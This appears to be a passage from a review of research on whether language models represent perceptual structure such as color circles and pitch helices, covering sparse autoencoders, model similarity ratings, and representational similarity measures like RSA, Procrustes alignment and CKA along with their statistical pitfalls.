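A researcher with access to a model's activations can look for dimensions in them directly. PCA usually gives the same axes for the same data, but an axis need not correspond to one concept. When the points are evenly spaced around a circle, even the first two axes are not fixed, because any perpendicular pair in the circle's plane captures the same variance.

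Sparse autoencoders find axes by a rule much like Hebart's. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, each with a fixed direction in activation space and a strength of zero or higher. There are usually many more features than coordinates, but training pushes the sum to match the original activation closely while keeping all but a few features at zero for any one activation. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one concept.

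A circle shows why that may fail. Four features pointing north, east, south and west can produce every point on it. A point 30 degrees north of east is 0.87 times east plus 0.50 times north. If the 12 months are evenly spaced on the circle and one is due north, eight of them need two of these features. With a separate feature for each month, every month needs only one. An autoencoder that has thousands of features and is trained to use few at a time may therefore break the circle into pieces.

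Bhalla, Fel and colleagues tested how far this happens in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They say an autoencoder captures a curve or surface if a small, fixed group of features can reconstruct all of it. The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different parts. They call it shattering when the parts hardly overlap, and dilution when many partly redundant features are active at each point.

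The first experiments used artificial data in 128 dimensions, made by adding together points from known shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Autoencoders with 512 features captured the shapes best when about four features were active at a time. The shapes shattered when fewer features were active and became diluted when more were.

The researchers then studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. They recorded activations of 4,096 numbers at layer 19 for concepts including colors, ages, temperatures, days and years, using sentences such as "They are 40 years old." They trained autoencoders of five designs on 500 million tokens of general text, with 32,768 or 65,536 features each. To see how many features it took to reconstruct a shape, they started with the single best feature, then repeatedly added the one that explained the most of what was left.

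On average, the reconstructions kept improving as features were added well beyond the number of dimensions each shape occupied. The autoencoders had therefore preserved the shapes but spread them across many features. For the days of the week, different features responded most strongly to different days. For years, some features tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A PCA plot showed each shape whole, but a researcher examining one feature at a time would have seen only a detector for Wednesdays or for years ending in 7.

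These findings come from one layer of one model, and the averages combine different concepts and autoencoder designs. Bhalla and colleagues say they analyzed only autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activations, but 9 of the 25 they list explained slightly less, between 84.1 and 84.9 percent. The difference is small, so it probably matters little.

The study also compared the autoencoders with one another. Their features pointed in different directions, and what individual features represented largely differed from one autoencoder to another. But within the activations for a single concept, the arrangement of the concept's values was very similar across autoencoders. The features resemble the axes of an MDS map in this respect, because they depend much more on the choice of method than the arrangement of the points does.

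Recovering a whole shape from an autoencoder requires finding out which features belong together. Grouping features that point in similar directions did not work, because features for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Grouping features by whether they tended to be active together or separately worked better, after allowing for how often each was active and for indirect links through other features. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on only nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature. When they applied it to a whole autoencoder, they recovered separate groups for colors, temperature and political bias, as well as one they had not been looking for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. They regard the grouping as a workaround until someone develops an autoencoder that treats a whole curve or surface as a single unit.

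## What map comes out when a model judges similarity?

Researchers need a model's activations to train an autoencoder or draw a PCA plot, but many AI companies do not release them. Ku and colleagues compare researchers without activations to psychologists before they had good ways to record from the brain, and recommend the psychologists' methods. A researcher can ask a model how similar two items are, fill a table with its answers, and scale the table as if the answers came from a person.

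### Sounds, colors and tastes described in text

In 2023, Marjieh and colleagues asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to judge similarity. They imagined landing on a planet whose extinct inhabitants had left only a huge archive of text, and asked how much of the inhabitants' perception a visitor could reconstruct from it. They treated the models' ratings as a lower bound on how much language reveals about perception.

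The models received descriptions in place of the sounds, colors and tastes. Tones appeared as frequencies in hertz and colors as hex codes, the six-digit codes that set the amounts of red, green and blue on a screen. Each prompt explained a scale from 0 to 1, gave people's actual ratings for three pairs as examples, and left a blank for the rating of a fourth pair. The researchers collected ten ratings of every pair from each model and averaged them. These are the main correlations they report with people's judgments:

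| Domain | Items | Human data | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | New | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | Already published | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Color | Ekman's 14 colors | Already published | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | New | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavors | Already published | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | Already published | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

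The correlations are highest where the descriptions contain numbers. The eight tones in the loudness test ran from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, so a model could do well by subtracting one level from the other. Timbre is the quality that makes a cello sound different from a French horn, and the instruments' names contain no numbers to subtract.

For consonants, GPT-4's correlation with people was higher than the correlation between two halves of the human group, which was 0.46. This doesn't mean GPT-4 judges consonants better than people do, because each half's average contains noise from its own raters, which lowers the agreement between the halves. Someone who knew the true averages exactly could reach a correlation with the human ratings of at least √0.46, or about 0.68.

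The images in GPT-4's training data don't seem to explain its results for color. GPT-4 beat the average of the other two models by 0.15 for color and by 0.16 for pitch, where images should be little help.

All three models are now several generations old. Researchers have since extended the method to other subjects, including whole numbers in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025).

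### Clues in the prompt

The three examples in each prompt give away more than the format of the answer. Here are the ones for pitch and color:

| Example pair | Separation | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 349 and 277 Hz | 4 semitones | 0.74 |
| 587 and 988 Hz | 9 semitones | 0.46 |
| 415 and 988 Hz | 15 semitones | 0.20 |
| Two oranges | 68 | 0.76 |
| Yellow-green and green | 204 | 0.45 |
| Red and blue | 402 | 0.02 |

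For the colors, the separation is the straight-line distance between the two codes' red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 255. In both sets, the ratings decrease almost linearly as the separation grows. A model that extended this pattern to the other pairs might get a fairly high correlation without any other information about colors or tones.

The pattern does not explain why the models' ratings, like people's, peaked at exactly 12 semitones, which is an octave. None of the pitch examples is an octave, so the models must have drawn on something else, such as the names of the notes or the fact that one frequency was double the other.

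A model might also have reproduced Ekman's color ratings from its training text, because they had been in print since 1954. Replacing wavelengths with hex codes makes that harder, and GPT-4 still produced a color circle after the researchers added nine intermediate colors missing from Ekman's set. The pitch ratings were new and gave the highest correlation of all, so copying can't be the general explanation. But new ratings do not rule out knowledge of the theory, because a model can learn from text that hues form a circle and that notes an octave apart sound alike.

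### Averaging before scaling

Marjieh and colleagues obtained a helix from GPT-3's pitch ratings, but they smoothed the ratings first. The 25 tones form 300 pairs but only 24 different intervals, and the researchers replaced each pair's rating with the average for its interval. This removes noise, but it also makes similarity depend only on how far apart two tones are, and scaling tends to turn similarities with this pattern into smooth waves.

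Averaging can also spread a feature of a few pairs to all the others. Thirteen of the pairs are an octave apart. Suppose a model recognized only four as octaves, perhaps because 440 and 880 Hz often appear together in text, and rated those four 1 and the other nine 0.4. The average would be 0.58, and smoothing would give all thirteen pairs that rating. The map could then have evenly spaced turns even though the model had treated most octaves like any other wide interval.

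The peak at 12 semitones is therefore evidence that octaves affect the ratings on average, but the regular shape of the helix is much weaker evidence that GPT-3 treated all the notes alike. Scaling the 300 original ratings would show how much of the helix depends on the smoothing.

### Matching colors without their labels

A correlation of 0.89 is hard to judge without knowing how well a simple formula would do. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) made that comparison for 93 colors in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They had ratings from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red–green color blindness, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same colors from hex codes. They also calculated distances between the colors from the codes' red, green and blue (RGB) values and from CIELAB coordinates.

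The researchers then tested whether they could match the colors in two tables without using labels. An algorithm looked for the pairing that made the tables agree best, so that if two colors were very different in one table, their partners would be very different in the other. The researchers ran it 500 times with different settings and starting points, and kept the pairing with the least disagreement. They used the labels only afterward, to check how many colors had been paired with themselves.

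This would not work for hues spaced evenly around a circle. With 12 such hues, turning and flipping the circle gives 24 pairings that fit equally well. The algorithm has to rely on irregularities, such as a crowded region or an unusually wide gap, and it succeeds only if both tables contain the same ones. These are the results for each table when compared with the ratings of people with typical color vision:

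| Source of the table | Rank correlation | Colors matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB formula | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5 |

Guessing would match one color on average. GPT-4's ratings therefore contained fine detail that neither formula captured, while GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's about as well as simple arithmetic on the codes did. Kawakita and colleagues collected their human ratings recently, so the models are less likely to have copied them than to have copied Ekman's.

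The number of matches can change sharply when similarity changes only a little, though. A rise in correlation from 0.71 to 0.77 goes with a jump from 4 matches to 85. Color-blind people's ratings matched those of people with typical vision for only 7 colors, although the two groups must agree about a lot. A low count can mean that the algorithm has rotated a largely similar map into the wrong position.

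Another type of model has done less well at a different color task. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compares people with 162 models that learn to match images with text, using a vocabulary of 100 words. In every family of models, a substantial share of the errors was well above the human baseline. These models don't answer questions as GPT-4 does, so the result doesn't contradict Kawakita's, but it shows that training on images doesn't guarantee humanlike color judgments.

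### Color circles from people who cannot see color

A language model's color circle comes from words, so the closest human comparison is with people who know color mainly through words. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, color-blind people's circle was flattened for the colors themselves but not for their names. Sayim and Jameson (2005), in *Semantic and Perceptual Representations of Color*, argue that people must have two representations, one that follows how their language relates color words and another that follows how colors look to them. The two have much the same shape in people with normal vision, so they are easy to confuse.

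Shepard and Cooper also tested a person with no working cone cells, who could not see hues. This person ranked color names roughly as people with normal vision did. The rankings of the totally blind participants all fell outside the normal range, though some overlapped with those of color-blind people.

*Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (Marmor, 1978) describes an early run of the same experiment, in which the color names of six people blind from birth fell into a warm cluster and a cool one, with almost no trace of a circle. Marmor repeated the task with 16 college students who had been blind from infancy, 16 who had lost their sight later, and 16 who could see. Each student ranked all 36 pairs of nine color names, and this time all three groups produced a circle. The early-blind group's map had only two errors: gold and yellow were in the wrong order, and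 so were purple and violet.

But the early-blind students differed much more among themselves. The group's map accounted for more than half of the variation in rankings for each of the 16 sighted students, but for only 7 of the 16 early-blind students. Marmor suggests that six people may have been too few to show the range of knowledge among blind people.

The students could easily have produced a circle by reciting the colors of the rainbow, so Marmor asked them how they had made their judgments. Of the early-blind students, five had thought of the spectrum or a color wheel and ten had not, but the two subgroups produced equally good circles. The students said they had learned about color mainly from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice about what to wear.

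Ordinary text does contain such information. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) analyzed how 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people rated nine colors on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and calm to angry. For each scale, they drew a line in a space of word embeddings from one adjective to its opposite, then measured where each color word fell along it. These positions predicted both groups' ratings, though less strongly for the blind group. A one-standard-deviation difference in position went with a difference of 0.46 standard deviations in blind people's ratings and 0.68 in sighted people's. Embeddings trained on fiction gave the best predictions, perhaps because fiction contains many expressions like "green with jealousy".

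People and models can therefore learn how colors relate without seeing them, but that knowledge doesn't automatically bring other abilities. Marmor notes that if the early-blind students suddenly gained sight, they still could not point to the color each name refers to. People may also know an object's color without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites an experiment in which most blind participants named the colors of fruits and vegetables accurately, but did not use color when they sorted the same items.

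The second task that Marjieh and colleagues gave the models is closer to pointing to colors, although the colors were given as hex codes, which are still text. They asked GPT-4 to choose one of 15 names for each of 330 Munsell colors. On an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers, while an earlier group of people scored at least 0.73 against the same speakers. GPT-4 called 46 of the colors turquoise, while people called 15 of them turquoise.

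The researchers then asked the same questions in Russian, which has separate everyday words for dark blue and light blue. GPT-4 divided the blues between those two words, as Russian speakers do. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so the categories in its answers depended on the language of the question as well as the color.

### Rating photographs of rocks

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so researchers can show them an item without naming it. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used photographs of 360 rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. They asked several models to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. Older image classifiers such as ResNet-50 can't give ratings, so for these they used the distances between the classifiers' internal representations.

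The researchers scaled each table by nonmetric MDS in eight dimensions, the number that Nosofsky and others had earlier chosen for people's ratings of the same rocks. They then used Procrustes alignment to turn each model's map toward the human one, and correlated the rocks' positions on each axis:

| Human axis | GPT-4o, 8 dimensions | GPT-4o, 10 dimensions | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, 8 dimensions | ResNet-50, 8 dimensions |
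|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Rough or smooth | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Organization | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Colorfulness | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Red–green hue | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Possibly shape | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The correlation for hue rises to 0.80 when GPT-4o's map has ten dimensions instead of eight. Two extra dimensions give the alignment more freedom, but not enough to explain this, since even the best-fitting combination of ten random axes would have a correlation of only about 0.17 with a given human axis across 360 rocks. Hue must have influenced GPT-4o's ratings, but too weakly to appear clearly in a map with only eight axes. A researcher who had stopped at eight might have concluded that hue hardly affected GPT-4o's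 ratings.

A high correlation in the table means only that the rocks fall in order of lightness, for example, along some direction in the map. It does not show that GPT-4o itself divides rocks into lightness, grain size and the rest, because the researchers chose the rotation that best fitted the human axes.

GPT-4o gave mostly low ratings until a second prompt encouraged it to use the middle of the scale. Despite the change in wording, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.92 and gave almost identical maps.

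### Predicting how people classify

Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the maps could predict what people do in a different task. They used the exemplar model of categorization, which Nosofsky published in 1986. It assumes that people remember individual examples of each category and classify a new item by its total similarity to them. The probability of putting item i in category J is

P(J | i) = (1 − ε) · (S_J)^γ / Σ_K (S_K)^γ + ε/M

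S_J is the sum of exp(−c·d) over the remembered examples in category J, where d is the distance on the map between the example and item i. The exponential is Shepard's, and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The sum in the denominator covers all M categories. A larger γ means people choose the most similar category more consistently, and ε is the share of answers that are guesses.

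Suppose a new rock is at distances 1 and 2 from two known granites, and at distances 2 and 3 from two known basalts. If c is 1, the new rock's total similarity is 0.37 + 0.14 = 0.50 to the granites and 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19 to the basalts, allowing for rounding. With γ at 1 and no guessing, the model predicts that people will call it granite 73 percent of the time. With γ at 2, the prediction rises to 88 percent.

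In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 igneous rocks into ten categories, which gives 1,200 probabilities to predict. Sanders and colleagues took the distances from each map in turn and adjusted only c, γ and ε. In a second analysis they added five properties that people had rated separately and let every dimension have its own weight, which brought the number of adjustable values to 16. These are the shares of the variation that each map explained:

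| Source of the map | Map alone | Map with five more properties and weights |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

Used alone, the maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's classifications better than the map from people's own similarity ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings are a less noisy version of human perception. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, while GPT-4o's rating of each pair was an average over its likely answers.

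Noise may not fully explain the models' advantage. In the second analysis, GPT-4o's lead shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 0.6, and Llama 4 Scout fell slightly behind, so part of the advantage may have come from properties that matter for classifying rocks and that the human map missed. A model may also recognize some rock types from its training and rate two granites as more similar for that reason. This would pull rocks of the same type together on its map, which should help predict the choices of people learning those types.

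More human ratings would help decide between these explanations. If noise is the main problem, the human map should catch up with GPT-4o's as each pair receives more ratings. If GPT-4o is using knowledge of geology, its lead should shrink for objects that belong to no established categories.

### From answers to internal states

A model can't give detailed, accurate ratings without some access to the relevant information. GPT-4's ratings of the 93 colors, for example, show that it distinguished more than a few broad groups such as reds and blues. The ratings are much weaker evidence of how a model stores that information. One program might place the 12 months on a circle and measure the distance around it. Another might store them as the numbers 1 to 12, find the difference between two of them, and subtract the result from 12 if it is more than 6. Both programs would produce the same table,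 so MDS would draw a circle for both.

The comparison may also create some of the map's structure. A model that rates two rocks processes both images together, whereas the distance between two stored representations comes from processing each image separately. Sanders and colleagues suggest this is one reason models that gave ratings predicted people's choices better than the image classifiers did. If so, the map describes the results of many comparisons, and the rocks may not have those positions in any layer of the model.

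Poor ratings are equally hard to interpret. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that cues such as asking a text-only model to imagine seeing something can move its internal representations closer to those of models trained on images. A model that gives poor ratings with one prompt may therefore do better with another. Similarity ratings may also be an unusually easy test. Language models do well on sensory similarity, but those tested in *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) did not reproduce the structure of people's ratings of what they could imagine.

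When a model's weights are public, a researcher can compare its answers with its activations using representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each layer, the researcher makes a table of distances between the activations for the same items and correlates it with the table of answers. A close match at one layer would identify where the model might get its ratings. Ku and colleagues emphasize that this match is only a correlation, and that the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the ratings change with them.

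## Are the color circle and the pitch helix found inside language models?

In 1970 Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that a thought represents a square through its relations to other thoughts, and does not have to be square itself. The thought of a square should have more in common with the thought of a rectangle than with that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this second-order isomorphism, because the relations among thoughts match the relations among their objects. In their experiment, people judged how similar 15 US states were in shape. The judgments were much the same whether people saw the outlines or only read the names.

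By this standard, a language model can represent colors much as people do even though nothing in it is colored. Its activations only have to be closer together for colors that people see as more similar, such as red and orange, than for less similar ones, such as red and green. Two recent studies looked for such a match in small open models. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found a color circle, but they found that musical pitches formed an arc instead of a helix. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found only a weak match with human color perception. The two studies measured the match differently.

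### Three measures of a match

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) began in neuroscience, where it is hard to match the thousands of small volumes of tissue measured by a brain scanner, the single cells recorded by an electrode, and the units of a computer model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, avoided this problem by comparing tables of the dissimilarities between items. The tables have the same items as rows and columns for every system.

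The usual score is a rank correlation. The researcher ranks all the pairs of items in each table from most to least alike, then correlates the two sets of ranks. Only the order of the pairs affects the score, so the fall-off function doesn't matter. The score also can't reflect anything the dissimilarity measure leaves out. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, note that a popular measure, 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns, doesn't depend on the overall level of activity. Cosine dissimilarity doesn't depend on the lengths of the activations.

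A high RSA score does not show that two maps have the same shape. Suppose people's judgments place 14 evenly spaced hues on a perfect circle, and a model places them on a straight line in the same order. The rank correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances is still 0.69, because most pairs that are close on the line are also close on the circle.

Procrustes alignment compares maps instead of tables. After turning one map to fit the other, Singh and Chopra calculate the score as

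1 − ½ · (sum of squared distances between matching points after alignment)

If each map is centered at the origin and scaled so that its squared coordinates sum to 1, a perfect match scores 1. The line and the circle score 0.56. Unrelated maps still score above zero because the method picks the rotation that aligns them best. Flat maps of randomly scattered points score about 0.3 on average with 14 items and 0.4 with 10. The score also ignores any information MDS discarded in making the maps.

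Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities. Loyola and colleagues convert each distance d to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance, and double-center the table as in classical scaling. If K and L are the two tables after this step, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

Each sum runs over every cell. Like RSA, CKA is unaffected by rotation and overall scale. Unlike a rank correlation, it depends on how large the similarities are, and it includes the diagonal, which compares each item with itself.

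The diagonal gives unrelated tables a positive score. Suppose the centered similarities spread evenly over *a* dimensions in one table and *b* in the other. If we shuffle the labels of one table at random, the average CKA is √(*ab*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items. With 100 items, two unrelated 25-dimensional tables score 0.25 on average, and a 25-dimensional table and an unrelated three-dimensional one score 0.09. With several thousand items, both values are close to zero.

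### How a score can mislead

Two systems can have matching tables for unrelated reasons. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained another on the same photographs, each with one pixel altered, and the pixel's position indicated the category. They arranged the ten positions so that categories far apart in the first network's activations had pixels far apart in the image.

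The second network learned to use only the pixel. It classified the altered photographs perfectly and the originals at close to chance. Yet on the altered photographs, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. When the researchers placed the pixels without following the first network's distances, the score was much lower. The same manipulation worked with recordings from macaque visual cortex. In a study of color codes or frequencies, the digits in the text could have the same effect as the pixel.

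The opposite error is also possible, where networks that compute the same thing look different. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks that compute whether a sum is odd or even can look less similar to each other than either does to a network that computes something much simpler, because simple features account for more of the variation in the activations.

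*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that, in simple linear networks, representational similarity analysis (RSA) reflects what a network computes only if the type of solution permits just one similarity table. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that symmetric inputs allow many equally good codes with different tables. A ring of evenly spaced hues would be one such input. The table can also drift as training continues. According to *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, standard scores also cannot distinguish networks that share circuits from networks that merely produce the same results.

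With small sets of items, ordinary significance tests exaggerate the evidence. Fourteen colors give 91 pairs, but these are not independent observations, since moving one color changes 13 of them. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe the usual remedy, which is to shuffle the item labels many times and see how often a shuffled table scores as high as the real one.

Some researchers instead estimate the uncertainty by drawing new sets of items from the original set, with repeats. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt leaves out pairs made of two copies of the same item. When 14 items are drawn from 14 colors, about 7 percent of all pairs are of this kind. Their dissimilarity is zero in both tables, so including them would give two unrelated tables a rank correlation of about 0.2. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* shows that including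 the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, produces the same kind of false correlation. Singh and Chopra draw their samples with repeats and do not mention leaving out pairs of copies.

A score also needs an upper limit for comparison, because even a perfect model cannot reach 1 if people's judgments are noisy. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling, and RSA software has estimated it since *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014). Without it, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.2 reflects a poor model or noisy data.

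### Eighteen color words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They started with the names that 51 Americans had given to each of 330 Munsell colors. For each of the 18 most common names, they calculated the average CIELAB position of the colors given that name. They then put each name into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations across sentences for each of three language models.

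The RSA score was Kendall's τ, which measures how often two similarity tables rank two pairs of colors in the same order. BERT scored 0.24 at its best layer, which means the rankings matched in about 62 percent of comparisons. The correlations were no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colors. But fastText, a set of word embeddings, scored 0.23, and a simple count of which words occur within three words of each other scored 0.17. Word statistics were therefore enough to produce much of the match.

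A second analysis by Abdou and colleagues gave higher scores. They fitted a weighted sum of coordinates to predict the position of each of the 330 colors in CIELAB, tested it on colors left out of the fitting, and subtracted the score obtained when the colors were randomly reassigned. By this measure, BERT explained up to 76 percent of the variation, and the simple baselines explained 70 to 72 percent.

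These figures are weak evidence about how the words are arranged. To represent a color that 40 people called red and 11 called orange, the researchers averaged the two words' activations in those proportions. A fitted sum can then succeed by learning the average position of each of the 18 names, even if the words' own activations are arbitrary. Reassigning the colors doesn't test this possibility, because it breaks the link between colors and names, but replacing each name's activations with a random list of numbers would.

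Larger versions of BERT had higher RSA scores than smaller ones. Color words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched human color space less well. Color words that often appeared in direct statements like "The banana is yellow" did not match it any better than other color words.

### A circle from color codes

Singh and Chopra tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. Their color prompts ended in a hex code, as in "The description of the color given as #9B081A", and their pitch prompts ended in a frequency in hertz. They recorded the last token's activation at every layer, calculated cosine dissimilarities, and applied MDS to each layer's dissimilarities. For human data on color, pitch and taste, they used the sets that Marjieh and colleagues had compiled for their rating experiments, with 14 colors, 25 tones and 10 flavors.

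In the first layers, the colors were in scattered local groups. They formed a circle in the early-middle layers, where the RSA and Procrustes scores peaked, and the circle lost its shape toward the final layers. Three of the models followed this pattern closely. In Qwen, the match recovered briefly in the deeper layers before declining again.

The tones formed a smooth arc in order of frequency, again most clearly in intermediate layers. Singh and Chopra describe an arc in three-dimensional maps as well as flat ones, so a missing third dimension doesn't explain why they saw no helix. But an arc doesn't rule out an octave effect, because the winding of a narrow helix could be hard to see in a map. The table itself is a better test, since a strong octave effect would make the average dissimilarity dip at 12 semitones.

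GPT-3's ratings of tones had produced a helix, although the researchers smoothed the ratings first. Singh and Chopra studied a different model, but both results could hold even for the same one. When a model rates two tones, the prompt contains both frequencies, so the model can detect that one is double the other. Singh and Chopra's prompts contain one tone each, so an octave relation would have to be part of how the model represents a single frequency.

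The arc may reflect the order of the numbers in the prompts rather than anything about sound. The prompts differ only in a number, and MDS bends a line into an arc when dissimilarity levels off at large distances, so any representation that keeps numbers in order could produce one.

For taste, the Procrustes scores were high but the RSA scores were lower, and both changed erratically from layer to layer. Singh and Chopra conclude that the models captured the overall arrangement of flavors better than the finer relations among them. With only ten flavors, though, a Procrustes score has to be well above 0.4 to mean much.

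Emotions held their arrangement through the later layers better than colors did. The human map of emotions came from published ratings of how pleasant, arousing and dominant the feeling behind each word is. Psychologists have often followed James Russell's 1980 proposal to arrange emotions in a circle, with pleasantness along one axis and arousal along the other. Singh and Chopra cite two other 2026 papers that also found emotions in a space of few dimensions, one by Choi and Weber and the other by Sun and colleagues, who describe their space as circular.

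The choice of distance can help produce an emotion circle. Suppose mild contentment is at (0.1, 0.1) and ecstasy at (1, 1), measured from a neutral point. The two lie in the same direction, so their cosine dissimilarity is zero. Cosine dissimilarity ignores intensity and leaves only directions, which form a circle in a plane. Singh and Chopra used it for both the human emotion ratings and the activations. Repeating the comparison with straight-line distance would show how much of the match between ratings and activations depends on the choice of distance.

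### Descriptions in many languages

Loyola and colleagues tested five text-only models and one that also accepts images on people's descriptions of colors, drawn from two collections. One has 8,521 descriptions in ten languages, mostly plain ones such as "dark green". The other has 21,364 in six languages and is more fanciful, with names like "garden's darkest night". The researchers averaged the activations of all the tokens in each description and used CKA to compare the results with distances in CIELAB.

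Alignment with CIELAB ranged from about 0 to 0.2. For the fanciful collection and the English part of the plain one, it peaked between layers 0 and 6 and was about 80 percent lower by the last layer. Layer 0 contains the token embeddings, before the model has combined any words.

Loyola and colleagues also compared languages by making a separate table for each and matching descriptions of the same colors. The scores for these comparisons ranged from 0.15 to 0.7. The six models' averages were between 0.56 and 0.71 at layer 0 and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last layer. They conclude that the models learn a geometry of color language that is partly shared between languages but only weakly tied to perception.

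The gap between the two ranges is weaker evidence than it looks. Activations usually vary in many more dimensions than CIELAB's three, and unrelated tables get a higher CKA when both have many dimensions. The effect is largest with few items, and comparisons with Portuguese can use at most the 159 different colors described in that language in the plain collection. Languages also share words. One Portuguese description is just "navy", which has the same embedding as the English word.

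The researchers checked their method by shuffling CIELAB coordinates, which gave scores near zero. But the chance score for these coordinates is low because they have only three dimensions. Shuffling the activations' labels separately for each layer and pair of languages would give the right baseline.

The models may still contain information about color despite their weak alignment with CIELAB. A probe trained on Mistral-7B's activations at layer 6 distinguished warm from cool colors with 96.7 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. A probe can use only the relevant directions, whereas CKA counts every direction in which the descriptions vary. The probe may also have succeeded by learning which color words are warm.

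Loyola and colleagues argue that the geometry predicts how well probes perform, and report a correlation of 0.70 across layers in one case. They calculated 120 such correlations, and 15 were significant, compared with about six expected by chance alone.

### Why the studies disagree

Both studies found that color structure peaks before the last layers and then fades. They disagree mainly about how strong it is, partly because they used different texts. A hex code specifies one color exactly, but "dark green" can describe many different greens. A model given those two words must produce the same activation for all of them, even though their CIELAB coordinates differ. "Shark skin" is vaguer still. The best possible score for descriptions is therefore below 1, and Loyola and colleagues do not estimate this maximum.

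Their results fit this explanation. English descriptions that contained a basic color word, such as "red" or "green", had peak scores between 0.31 and 0.41. The others peaked between 0.07 and 0.10.

The texts may also explain why the peaks come at different depths. "Green" is an ordinary word whose embedding can already reflect how people use it, so descriptions can match color space at layer 0. The pieces of a hex code mean little separately, so a model has to combine them before it can represent the color, and the circle would appear in later layers.

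Pooling, the step that turns the activations of several tokens into one, has a less predictable effect. Loyola and colleagues compared three methods on up to 1,000 English descriptions. Taking the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens gave results similar to averaging. These are the peak scores for averaging and for the third method, which uses only the last token:

| Model | Average of all tokens | Last token only |
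|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Using only the last token, as Singh and Chopra did, raised the score slightly for two models and reduced it almost to zero for others. So pooling alone can't explain why Singh and Chopra found more structure, especially since one of their models was a Gemma.

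The results also depend on what the activations are compared with. Singh and Chopra used people's ratings, while Loyola and colleagues used CIELAB distances, which are calculated with a formula. CIELAB distances matched people's ratings only roughly in Kawakita's study, so a model that reproduced the ratings exactly would still not match CIELAB perfectly. The ratings that Singh and Chopra used also cover vivid colors that differ mainly in hue, while the descriptions that Loyola and colleagues used include light, dark and grayish colors too, which gives a model more relations to get wrong.

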